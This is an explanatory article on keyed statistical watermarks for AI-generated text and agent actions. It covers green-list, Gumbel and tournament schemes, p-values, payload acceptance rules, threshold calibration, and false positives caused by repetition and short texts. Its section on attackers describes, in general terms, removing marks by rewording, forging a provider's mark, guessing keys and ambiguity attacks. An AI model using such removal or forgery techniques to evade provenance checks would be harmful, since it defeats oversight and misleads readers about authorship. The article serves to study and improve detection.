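# Keyed statistical watermarks for machine-generated text and actions: false positives, payload length, redundancy and forgery

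## What is a keyed watermark, and what does finding one show?

A keyed watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in machine-generated text. The system that writes the text makes many small random choices, and a secret number called the watermark key supplies the randomness. The result reads as ordinary prose. Someone who has the key can work out which choice it would have favoured at each step and count how often the text matches. More matches than chance would explain are evidence that the system helped write the text. The same method applies to records of an AI agent's actions, since an agent also chooses among options.

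Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of a typical vocabulary as 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model uses the text so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

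A watermark can do more when the model has several plausible next tokens to draw from. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would fit about equally well. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits. The usual measure of this freedom of choice is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the candidate tokens. Two equally likely words give one bit of entropy. A word at 99% with a single alternative at 1% gives about 0.08 bits, which leaves almost no room for a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the sentence about the quick brown fox and a standard line of code that sums an array as examples where a person and a model would produce the same tokens.

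A keyed watermark uses a pseudorandom function, which takes the key and some other input and returns a number. The same inputs always return the same number, but the outputs look random to anyone without the key. The embedder (the part of the generating system that writes the mark) feeds in the key and the last few tokens, and uses the result in place of a fresh random number. The verifier is whoever tests for the mark, normally someone who holds the key. Because the preceding tokens are in the text, the verifier can compute the same numbers months later without a log of the conversation. Anthropic compares this to a board game whose players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is as fair as before, but someone who knows pi can look at the list of moves and recognise where they came from. The analogy is good except that anyone can look up pi, while the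 scheme depends on the key staying secret.

Designs differ in how the keyed number influences which token is drawn. Kirchenbauer and colleagues raise the probability of tokens on a "green list", while SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Anthropic adapted, changes only the source of the randomness.

### From agreement to evidence

In a simplified watermark, the key favours one of two equally good words at each of 20 places in a text. The test starts from the null hypothesis that whoever wrote the text had no knowledge of the key. If that is true, each place agrees with the key half the time, and the verifier should find about ten agreements. If the verifier finds 18, the chance of getting at least that many by luck is 211 in 1,048,576, or about 1 in 5,000. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.

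Anthropic writes that its key lets one assign a probability that Claude generated a text. Calculating that probability from a p-value also requires an assumption about how common marked text was in the collection the sample came from, so a p-value of 1 in 5,000 does not mean that the odds are 5,000 to 1 against a human author.

The verifier fixes a threshold in advance. In the 20-place example, accepting at 16 agreements lets through about 0.6% of unmarked texts, and accepting at 15 lets through about 2.1%. Unmarked text that passes is a false positive. Marked text that fails is a missed detection, and a stricter threshold produces more of those. Longer texts make this trade-off easier because they contain more choices to count. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's figures for its own text watermark, textGrain. With the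 threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, as expected, because mathematical writing leaves so little choice of wording.

### Payloads and acceptance rules

A watermark can be designed only to be detected, or it can also carry a payload, which is a string of bits that encodes something such as a user or owner identifier. Suppose a writing service gives each account an 8-bit number, from 0 to 255, and embeds it in everything the account generates. Account 77 is 01001101 in binary, so the keyed choices in its texts are biased one way to encode each 0 and another way to encode each 1.

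The verifier can run a presence test, which checks for the mark without reading the number. The threshold then sets the false-positive rate, for example at 1%.

Under an any-payload rule, the verifier decodes eight bits from the text and accepts it if they match any payload the service has issued. A simple decoder returns eight bits even from unmarked text. If the service has issued all 256 possible payloads, every unmarked page passes. If it has issued only ten, and the decoded bits behave like fair coin tosses, about 3.9% of unmarked pages pass (10 in 256).

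Under a named-payload rule, the verifier writes down "77" before the test and accepts only that payload. About 0.4% of unmarked pages (1 in 256) then pass.

With the same key, decoder and page, the false-positive rate is 100%, 3.9% or 0.4%, depending on which payloads the verifier was prepared to accept. A watermark's false-positive rate therefore can't be interpreted without the acceptance rule. The lower rates apply only if the verifier names the acceptable payloads before decoding the page. A verifier who reads 77 off the page and then declares an interest in account 77 has accepted any payload, so the false-positive rate is 100%.

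The largest commercial deployments avoid the issue for now by testing only whether a mark is present. Anthropic says its mark identifies no person, organisation or chat, and OpenAI's detector, by Rijo's account, returns only whether it finds a mark.

### What attackers want

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to make the test give a wrong result. Attackers have quite different aims, and a defence against one kind of attack can be useless or even harmful against another.

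A familiar attack is removal, in which someone has marked text and wants the verifier to miss the mark, like a student who rewords a chatbot's essay. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite will remove its mark, but says light editing probably will not.

A forger wants the verifier to accept as genuine something that the key holder's system never produced, or that someone changed after it was produced. In *Mitigating Watermark Stealing Attacks in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who puts a provider's mark on misinformation or hate speech so that the provider takes the blame. They define a watermark as unforgeable if no computationally feasible attacker without the key, even after collecting marked responses from the model,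 has more than a negligible chance of producing new text that passes. Read literally, this definition counts a genuine response with one word changed as a forgery if it still passes, so a mark built to survive light editing fails the definition by design. Aremu and colleagues note that many existing schemes prioritize robustness to paraphrasing over resistance to forgery. In their own experiments, the forger has the narrower goal of producing harmful text that passes and that the provider's model would have refused to write.

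In key guessing, an attacker tries to find the secret key or an equivalent key, meaning another key that works well enough to read or write the mark. An attacker who finds a key that writes the mark can forge it at will. A key that reads the mark also makes removal easier, because the attacker can run the test after each edit. An ambiguity attack is a variant that doesn't require anyone else's secret key. The attacker takes an existing text, searches for a key under which it happens to look marked, and then claims the text as their own.

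The null hypothesis in a watermark test is that the writer had no knowledge of the key. If a forger has learned part of the pattern, that hypothesis is false and the test correctly rejects it, with a p-value that may be one in a billion. It would still be wrong to conclude that "our model wrote this", because a low false-positive rate only means that the pattern is unlikely to appear by coincidence.

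### What a positive result supports

A positive result shows that a system with the key probably influenced the material, if the key has stayed secret, no attacker has learned the mark, and the rule the verifier actually used has a low false-positive rate. It does not show who wrote a given sentence. Anthropic claims only probable influence, and its test cannot separate text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every word, even if a human wrote the original novel. When Claude only proofreads, just its corrections carry the mark, and these are often too few to detect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that people may also cut marked text, alter it or splice it into other writing afterwards.

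The mark also doesn't show whether a statement is true, since the key influences word choices such as "overcast" or "grey" without regard to the actual weather. It isn't enough to assign blame either. Without a payload, it doesn't identify anyone, and a payload would identify only an account, not the person using it or what they intended. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a law firm's alert to clients, adds two practical worries. A detector could flag a mostly human passage because of AI-assisted editing, and only the provider can run the test, so nobody else can confirm the result. The second problem looks harder to fix. Where the same key writes and reads the mark, publishing it so that outsiders can check would also let anyone forge the mark.

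A negative result is even less informative, because the text may come from another company's model with a different key, may be too short for detection, or may have been thoroughly rewritten.

People often confuse two other techniques with watermarking. AI-detection software such as Pangram has no key and estimates authorship from style. Fairoze, Garg and Jha expect this approach to become less accurate as models improve, because developers design the models to produce realistic text. Signed metadata is a note attached to a file with a cryptographic signature. It can hold far more detail than a watermark, but a screenshot can remove it, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains.

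### From images and audio to text

Digital watermarking developed in the 1990s for photographs, film and recorded music, where rights holders wanted to trace copies. An image has millions of pixel values and a recording has tens of thousands of samples per second, and an embedder can change them by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern derived from a key. Finished text is harder to mark this way because even one changed letter is visible. Language models avoid this problem because the mark can be added while the words are being chosen. Anthropic traces its family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and the green-list method followed in 2023.

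Google DeepMind announced SynthID in August 2023 as a beta test for images, according to PPC Land. Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024) reported its extension in May 2024 to text from the Gemini app and website. By then OpenAI also had a text detector but had not released it. The company confirmed this in August 2024, according to The Decoder (2024). It called evasion "trivial" and worried that the detector could be unfair to non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing.

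Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers serving the European market to mark AI-generated content, with a transition period for older models. According to Anthropic, about 190 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice. Google is one of them, though Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, complained that too many overlapping labels could confuse the people the rules are meant to help.

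Anthropic has the widest coverage. By early December 2026 it listed 19 Claude models whose text carries the mark, and it applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to confine it to a region. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. The detector is in private preview for eligible bodies, including regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and for some businesses with compliance duties.

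OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". On 5 October 2026 the company said it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Developers anywhere can turn on the mark for select models through OpenAI's API, where it is off by default. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, which OpenAI is keeping off the public web because of the risk of false positives and false negatives.

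In a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a developer of a small EU-based game asked whether text from the Gemini API carries a watermark. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said it does not, but a later reply corrected this and said it does. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* announces a public detector for images, video and audio. The forum replies confirm that no public tool exists for text from Google's hosted models, so the developer cannot check for the watermark that the game may have to rely on for compliance.

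## How is a text tested for a watermark?

The game developer could not build a detector without Google's key, even though the detector's calculation is short. The verifier scores each token for how well it fits the keyed random numbers, then compares the total with what unmarked text would produce. This takes little compute because it doesn't require running the language model. The best-known designs are green lists, Gumbel sampling and tournament sampling. They differ in how the key influences the choice of token, and so in what the verifier adds up.

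### Green lists

To write one token with the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the embedder goes through four steps:

1. It runs the language model on the text so far. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, a raw score that the software later converts into a probability.
2. It puts the key and the preceding token through a hash function, which scrambles them into a number, and uses that number to start a random number generator.
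3. With the generator, it splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a fixed fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, converts the logits to probabilities and draws a token.

The next token gets a new split because the preceding token has changed. The embedder can hash several preceding tokens instead of one. That makes the lists harder to work out from samples, but one edited word changes the lists for several words after it.

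Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e^δ before the software rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, and only "overcast" is green. The probability of "overcast" rises to 88%. If a red word instead starts at 99% and a green one at 1%, the red word keeps 93%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that never picks a red token. This makes the watermark stronger, but the model cannot write "Obama" after "Barack" when "Obama" is on the red list.

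The verifier repeats steps 2 and 3 for each token in the text and counts how many are on their green list. The test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens tested and γ is the green fraction of the vocabulary. Unmarked text should have about γT green tokens, because the key splits the vocabulary independently of the writer's choices. The square root is the standard deviation of that count, so z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT. The strength δ does not appear because the false-positive calculation concerns only text written without the key.

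Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest classifying a text as watermarked when z > 4. If z follows a normal distribution, about 1 unmarked text in 32,000 would be misclassified. In their experiment with 200-token passages, γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, a passage needed at least 129 green tokens to pass this test. Marked passages had 159.5 on average, and 98.4% of them passed.

### Twenty-eight green tokens out of 36

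The same paper opens with a marked passage of 36 tokens and γ = 0.25. Unmarked text of that length should have 9 green tokens, and this passage has 28. The standard deviation is √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 2.6, so the excess of 19 tokens is more than seven standard deviations. The paper gives z as 7.4 and the p-value as 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. (Its own formula gives 7.31 and 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, which is a small discrepancy compared with the next one.)

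Those p-values come from the normal distribution, which is only an approximation here. If each token independently has a 25% chance of being green, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the tail is a short sum:

P(G ≥ 28) = Σ C(36, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75³⁶⁻ᵏ, for k from 28 to 36, ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹

That is about 1 in 22 billion. The published p-value is about 1 in 17 trillion, which is too small by a factor of more than 700. The error makes no practical difference for this passage because both numbers are tiny.

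The normal curve has the same mean and standard deviation as the binomial and follows it closely near the mean. From 12 green tokens to 13, the binomial probability falls to 62% of its previous value and the normal curve to 60%. From 28 to 29, the binomial falls to 9.2% and the normal curve to 5.6%. The normal curve drops slightly too fast at each step away from the mean, and these errors multiply. The central limit theorem, which justifies the normal curve, guarantees only that the difference between the two probabilities becomes small, so their ratio can still be very large when both are close to zero.

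The direction of the normal curve's error depends on γ. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, the count in 36 tokens can be 27 above its mean but only 9 below, which makes the upper tail heavier than the normal curve's. With γ = 0.5, the normal curve can instead overestimate the tail probability. If all 16 tokens in a text are green, z is exactly 4, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 32,000 under the normal curve, but the true probability is 1/2^16, or 1 in 65,536.

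At working thresholds the gap is smaller but still matters. For 36 tokens and γ = 0.25, the rule z > 4 flags any text with 20 or more green tokens. About one in 11,000 unmarked texts reaches that count, nearly three times the nominal rate. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) compared observed green counts with the normal curve and found close agreement, with small deviations in the tails. Those deviations matter to a verifier who wants a very low false-positive rate, because that rate depends on the tails.

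The remedy is to compute the binomial tail, which any statistics package can do. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, use it as the p-value for green lists. *WaterSeeker* (2024), a method for finding marked segments inside long documents, uses the binomial for segments shorter than 200 tokens and the normal curve for the rest. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the binomial is exact only if the embedder colours each token by a separate coin toss. A green list of fixed size makes the colours dependent, since each green token leaves one fewer place for the others, but in a vocabulary of 50,000 the dependence between any two tokens is tiny. Repetition in real text is a larger concern, because it means the tokens are not independent draws.

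### Gumbel sampling

A green list changes how often the model picks each word. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, a word at 99% with one alternative at 1% would appear only about 97.7% of the time, averaged over all possible keys, and the alternative would appear more than twice as often as without the watermark. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's watermark, calls a scheme distortion-free if every token keeps exactly the model's probability when averaged over the random seed.

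*My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* explains Scott Aaronson's 2022 proposal in the easy case, where the model rates several tokens equally. The embedder uses the key to give each token a number, then picks the token with the highest one. The choice looks random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can later see that the chosen tokens' numbers are suspiciously high.

When the probabilities differ, the embedder gives each token v a keyed number r between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest value of

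r_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the model's probability for that token. Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.7 and keyed number 0.5, while "grey" has probability 0.3 and keyed number 0.8. The values are 0.37 and 0.48, so the text says "grey". A less likely word can win, but it needs a higher number to do so.

Fernandez and colleagues prove that picking the token with the largest r^(1/p) leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The token with the largest r^(1/p) also has the smallest −ln(r)/p. If r is uniformly random, −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random, at an average rate of p per minute. With one alarm per token, the chance that a given token's alarm rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates are the model's probabilities, which sum to one, so this chance is p. The method's name comes from an equivalent rule that adds random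 noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability.

The verifier looks up the keyed number r_t of each token that actually appears and computes

S = −Σ ln(1 − r_t)

Values of r close to 1 add a lot to this score. In unmarked text the r values are uniformly random, so each term averages 1 and the total over T tokens follows a gamma distribution with mean T. The verifier computes the p-value from that distribution. For instance, a 36-token text that scores 54 has a p-value of about 0.4%, whereas a normal approximation would give about 0.13%.

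In marked text, the average term for a token of probability p is the harmonic number of 1/p. For p = 1/2 that is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and for p = 1/4 it is about 2.08. For p = 1 it is 1, the same as in unmarked text.

With Gumbel sampling, the key and the context determine every token, so the same prompt always produces the same reply, and a repeated phrase can send the text into a loop. To vary the replies, TextSeal switches at random between two keys during generation. The verifier scores each token under both keys and combines the results, which weakens the signal somewhat.

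### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text picks each token by a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, illustrate it with three layers. The embedder hashes the key and the last four tokens into a seed. For each layer, the seed gives every token in the vocabulary a g-value of 0 or 1. The embedder then draws eight candidates from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher layer-1 g-value advances, with ties broken at random. The four winners form new pairs and compete on their layer-2 values. The remaining two compete on their layer-3 values, and the winner becomes the next token.

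Dathathri and colleagues mostly use 30 layers. Played out literally, that would take more than a billion candidates for every token. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) sets out the shortcut, which updates the probabilities one layer at a time:

p′ = p(1 + g − r)

Here p and p′ are a token's probabilities before and after the layer, g is its g-value, and r is the combined probability of all tokens whose g-value is 1. If "overcast" has a g-value of 1, "grey" has 0 and both start at 50%, then r is 0.5 and "overcast" rises to 75%. Another key could just as easily swap the two g-values, and "overcast" would fall to 25%. Over random keys, g and r both average one half, so they cancel and p′ averages p. Each further layer uses fresh g-values and cancels in the same way, so the tournament is distortion-free with any number of layers. *Tracing Provenance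 and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) relies on this result for its multi-round watermark. The guarantee holds for two candidates per match. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a version with larger matches, which gives a stronger mark but distorts the text.

For detection, the verifier recomputes the g-values of the tokens in the text and takes their mean over all m layers and T tokens:

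Score = (1/mT) Σ_t Σ_ℓ g_ℓ(x_t)

In this formula, x_t is the token at position t and ℓ is the layer. Unmarked text should score about 0.5, like the fraction of heads in mT coin tosses. A text of 200 tokens with 30 layers gives 6,000 tosses, and the standard deviation of their mean is about 0.0065, so even a score of 0.53 is more than four standard deviations above 0.5.

A plain mean weights all layers equally, although early layers carry more evidence because each layer uses up some of the available entropy. For two equally likely words, the chosen word has a g-value of 1 in the first layer 62.5% of the time and in the second about 60.9% of the time. SynthID-Text therefore has a score that gives early layers more weight, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) omits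 the weighted score from its comparison because there is no simple formula for that score on unmarked text, and because it performs about as well as the plain mean, especially at high temperatures.

A watermark that preserves the probabilities of each token does not quite preserve those of a whole reply. When the same four tokens recur, they produce the same seed, which biases the choice of the next token in the same way again. SynthID-Text therefore leaves out the watermark when a context repeats within a reply. Google tested this configuration on about 20 million live Gemini responses. The thumbs-up rates for marked and unmarked text differed by 0.01 percentage points and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02, both well within chance.

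It is harder to say which distortion-free design detects better. Dathathri and colleagues found that tournament sampling, which SynthID-Text uses, is more detectable than Gumbel sampling at the same text length, mainly at low temperatures. The two performed similarly when entropy was high. Sander and colleagues report that their version of Gumbel sampling is more detectable than SynthID-Text at any given level of variety in the replies. Each team found that its own scheme detected better, and the two comparisons used different models and settings.

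### How much evidence one token carries

All three designs depend on the model having a real choice. The formulas above give the average result for a single token when the model is choosing between two words:

| Design | Unmarked text | Two words at 50% each | One word at 99%, one at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (γ = 0.5, δ = 2): chance the token is green | 50% | 69% | 51.7% |
| Gumbel sampling: average score | 1 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
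| Tournament, first layer: chance the g-value is 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 50.5% |

In every row, the even choice gives at least ten times the signal of the lopsided one. Much of the text in code is closing brackets, keywords and variable names that the program has already used, and at those points the model often puts nearly all its probability on one token. The same is often true in quotations and set phrases.

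Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure this with what they call spike entropy, S = Σ p/(1 + cp), where the sum runs over the candidate tokens and c is a constant that depends on γ and δ. S is lowest when all the probability sits on one token. They prove that a marked text has, on average, at least

T × S × γe^δ / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1))

green tokens, where S is now the average over the text. For their 200-token passages S was 0.807 and the formula guarantees 142 green tokens, against the 159.5 they observed. If every token is forced, S falls to its minimum and the guarantee drops to exactly γT, which is what unmarked text would have.

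All the passages that the detector missed were in the quarter with the lowest spike entropy. One was a hockey report full of templated dates and times, with z = 2.40. In another, the model had reproduced a footballer's quotation almost word for word from its training data, and z was −1.13, slightly below the average for unmarked text.

Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to have less uncertainty, or entropy, in their choice of next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce it further. If so, a detector will need longer texts from better models to get the same evidence.

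### How length grows as the threshold tightens

The excess of green tokens in a marked text grows in proportion to its length T, while the standard deviation grows only with √T. The z-score therefore grows with √T, so doubling the threshold requires four times as many tokens. Suppose every token is an even choice between two words, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The average z-score reaches 2.33, for a false-positive rate of 1%, at about 37 tokens. It reaches 4 at about 110 tokens, 5 (1 in 3.5 million) at about 170, and 6 (1 in a billion) at about 250, which is less than seven times the length needed for a 1% rate.

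At those lengths only about half of marked texts pass, so a verifier who wants to catch nearly all of them needs longer texts. Raising the threshold can sharply reduce detection of weak marks. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised it from 4 to 5 on 200-token passages, detection fell from 98.4% to 97.8% with δ = 2 and from 76.7% to 50.4% with the weaker mark, δ = 1.

Low entropy increases the length of text needed far more than a strict threshold does. If every token is a choice between two options with probabilities of 99% and 1%, the average z-score reaches 4 only after about 14,000 tokens. The signal per token is about 11 times weaker than in the even case, and the required length grows with the square of that factor.

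Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, proves a floor for distortion-free schemes that mark one token at a time. Let f be the largest acceptable rate for both false positives and missed detections, and H the average entropy per token in bits. No such scheme can work with fewer than

log₂(1/(4f)) / H

tokens. At one bit per token the floor is 5 tokens for f = 1% and 28 for one in a billion. Each thousandfold tightening adds about ten tokens. The floor is low because it lets the verifier use everything about the model, including its probabilities at each step.

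A verifier with only the text and the key needs much more text when free choices are rare. Suppose one token in ten is an even choice and the other nine are forced. The forced tokens add noise to the score but no signal, so the verifier needs about a hundred times as much text as it would if every token were an even choice. Lattimore shows that a verifier able to recognise and skip the forced tokens would need only about ten times as much.

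TextSeal's detector comes close to this by running a smaller language model over the text to estimate the entropy at each position. It gives the least certain positions ten times the weight of the most certain ones. Lattimore tried changing the score instead, so that a few very high keyed numbers count for more. The new score is provably better in some low-entropy cases, but it did slightly worse than Aaronson's in brief trials on real language.

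Fernandez and colleagues gave the verifier the generating model's own probabilities so it could weight each token optimally. This produced extremely low p-values on unedited marked text. After any editing, however, the p-values rose to at least as high as those from Aaronson's ordinary score, because changing a word also changes the probabilities the model calculates for the words after it.

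## How often does unmarked text pass, and how often is too often?

Researchers who run detectors over large collections of unmarked text often find more false positives, sometimes several times more, than the formulas for green lists, Gumbel sampling and tournament sampling predict. A verifier can use these formulas to calculate the threshold for any chosen false-positive rate, but they assume that each token of unmarked text matches the key independently and with a known probability. In practice, people repeat themselves, English writers use many of the same phrases, and some texts are too short for the usual approximations.

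### Repeated phrases

In 2023 Fernandez and colleagues tested 256 tokens from each of 100,000 Wikipedia texts in many languages under ten keys, which gave a million results for each design and setting. Earlier researchers had tried their detectors on only about 500 unmarked texts. The standard test, which converts a z-score to a p-value with the normal curve, flagged far more of the Wikipedia texts as watermarked than it should have.

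Part of the excess false positives came from the normal approximation, and exact binomial and gamma calculations removed that part. The rest came from repeated text. When the same words recur, so do the pseudorandom numbers, and the test wrongly counts each recurrence as independent evidence.

The worst cases are formatted pages. One unmarked Wikipedia text, an entry on a genus of thrips (a kind of insect), had a bullet list whose tokens kept recurring, and the green-list test gave it a p-value of 10⁻²¹. Repetition can produce such a low p-value. Suppose that one combination of context and token fills 100 of the 256 positions, and a quarter of the vocabulary is green. One key in four makes that combination green, and with it all 100 positions. If a quarter of the other 156 tokens are also green, the text has 139 green tokens compared with an expected 64, and z is 10.8.

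A longer context recurs less often, and the measured rates moved closer to the formula as Fernandez and colleagues lengthened the context. But they estimate that the standard test would need a context much longer than eight tokens to give reliable p-values. At that length, the mark would be less likely to survive editing.

They found a better remedy, which is for the verifier to count each combination of context and token only the first time it appears. With this rule and the exact tests, the measured rates matched the formula at every context length except zero, where the green list never changes and slightly too many unmarked texts still passed. They also tried skipping every token whose context had appeared before, even if the token itself was new, which works too but discards more evidence and so misses more marked text. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) also counts each combination only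 once, but its watermark scores bytes, the units in which computers store characters, instead of tokens. A verifier can also score the same text under many random keys and see how unusual the real key's score is.

### One key for every text

Phrases that recur across texts can still skew the false-positive rate after repeats within each text are removed. Wang and Li prove that their test has exactly the stated false-positive rate, but their proof fixes one text and averages over random keys. A company instead picks one key and applies it to millions of texts. If that key makes "the" green after "of", nearly every English text gains a green token, whoever wrote it. Other common phrases will be red under the same key and cancel some of this effect, but not necessarily all of it.

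*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, a 2025 study from Meta, gives the example of a key that shifts the expected share of green tokens from 0.5 to 0.505. The figure illustrates the problem and is not a measurement. The effect on z for a text of T tokens is

(0.505T − 0.5T) / √(0.25T) = 0.01√T

Length makes this error worse, although it helps with almost everything else in watermark detection. If the scores follow the normal curve apart from this shift, the false-positive rates become:

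| Tokens | Shift in z | Nominal rate 1% | Nominal rate 1 in 32,000 (z > 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.16 | 1.5% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9% | 1 in 740 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 80% | 20% |

A key whose expected share is half a percentage point too high is nearly harmless for an essay but useless for a long book. A key with an expected share of 0.495 would pass less unmarked text but also miss more marked text.

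The Meta researchers tried to avoid such keys by screening. For each combination of tokenizer and watermark design, they tested 50 candidate keys on 100 unmarked texts of 800 characters. On unmarked text, a good key should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they kept the key with the most even spread.

The screening was probably too small to find a bad key. Even with a perfect key, the average of 100 uniformly distributed p-values has a standard deviation of 0.029. The averages for the candidate keys had a standard deviation of 0.029 to 0.044, so most of the differences between them look like noise. At 800 characters, or roughly 200 tokens, a 0.505 key would lower the average p-value only from 0.50 to about 0.46, which a sample of 100 can easily miss.

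Their second check is stronger evidence. They ran the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents, averaging 715 tokens and reaching 100,000 at most, and the measured false-positive rates matched the theoretical ones. At 715 tokens, a 0.505 key would have doubled a nominal 1% rate, which would show clearly in a sample of that size. Sander and colleagues ran a similar check for TextSeal on a million Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens and found no excess false positives, with or without extra weight on the less predictable tokens.

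*DenMark* (2026) measures how much the false positive rate varies between keys for a watermark on diffusion language models, which fill in text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its detector sets thresholds from unmarked text, separately for each 25-token band of length. At a nominal rate of 1%, the measured rate across 100 random keys averaged about 0.6% on both models tested, and the worst key reached 0.98%. So the choice of key need not matter much when the thresholds already keep the average rate below the nominal one. A company that plans to test whole books should still check its own key on unmarked books, because a check on short passages would hardly reveal a small bias.

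### Very short texts

In a short text the number of matches can take only a few values, so a normal curve approximates its distribution poorly. For example, if a quarter of the vocabulary is green and both tokens of a two-token text are green, z is 2.45. This is above 2.33, the threshold the normal curve gives for a 1% false-positive rate. But both tokens are green in one of every 16 unmarked texts, so the real rate is 6.25%.

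Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured an error of about this size in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*. Their watermark changes finished text by swapping characters for look-alikes, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", and inserting invisible characters. The detector has the original text as well as the key. On Arabic spans of two code points, roughly two characters, a threshold set with the normal approximation for a 1% false-positive rate gave a rate of 5.4%. Two characters are too little evidence for accusing a writer, and the figure does not carry over directly to watermarks in word choice. But the normal approximation can cause the same kind of error there, and an exact calculation avoids it.

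Nemecek and colleagues instead set their thresholds by experiment. For each combination of language, text length and type of editing, they scored 400 to 1,000 unmarked samples and put the threshold at the 99th percentile. With fresh keys, the false-positive rate averaged 1.01% across combinations, but it varied widely between them and reached 5.0% for one in Indonesian. The 99th percentile of 400 scores depends on only the four or so highest, so chance alone can easily put the threshold's true false-positive rate anywhere from 0.3% to 2.2%.

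### Setting the threshold from real text

Setting the threshold from real text also corrects for deviations from the formula that nobody has explained. In *ChainMark* (2026), a threshold calculated to pass 1% of unmarked text passed 2.1%. The scores had heavier tails than the normal curve, meaning extreme values were more common. Recalculating the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of real unmarked scores lowered the rate to 1.2% and still caught every marked text in the test. For rates of 0.5% or lower, *ChainMark* recommends reading the threshold directly from the ranked scores, because the mean and standard deviation do not capture the tails.

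The formula can also overestimate how often unmarked text passes. *TANGO* (2026), another watermark for diffusion models, scores two kinds of unmarked text. Strings of random tokens behaved as the theory predicts, with a mean z of −0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.99. Ordinary web text had a mean of −0.46 and a standard deviation of 1.08, because the colours of neighbouring tokens are not independent. At a threshold of 4, the lower mean outweighs the wider spread, so web text should pass less often than the formula predicts. But if the scores follow a normal curve with that mean and standard deviation, the wider spread outweighs the lower mean at thresholds above about 5.75, and web text passes more often than predicted.

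The larger difficulty is choosing which text to calibrate on. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each token, and set the threshold to flag 1% of unmarked text from the model itself. On one model, OLMoE, that threshold flagged about 0.9% of the model's own unmarked text, but 4.7% of human text and 4.1% of text from another family of models. For a DeepSeek model, the last two figures were 2.9% and 1.8%. The paper then computed a threshold for each of four kinds of unmarked text and used the strictest, which detects somewhat less watermarked text.

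*Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) found almost no such difference. At a false-positive rate of 5%, its detector caught 98.7% of marked text whether the researchers set the threshold on human writing or on the model's own unmarked output. But the people and the model had continued the same passages, so the two kinds of text were unusually well matched, and 5% is a lenient limit. The researchers warn that their results imply no universal false-positive rate for human writing. A university that wants to test chemistry reports by second-language students should measure the rate on such reports, written without AI, rather than rely on a rate measured on Wikipedia text.

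### What a clean trial can establish

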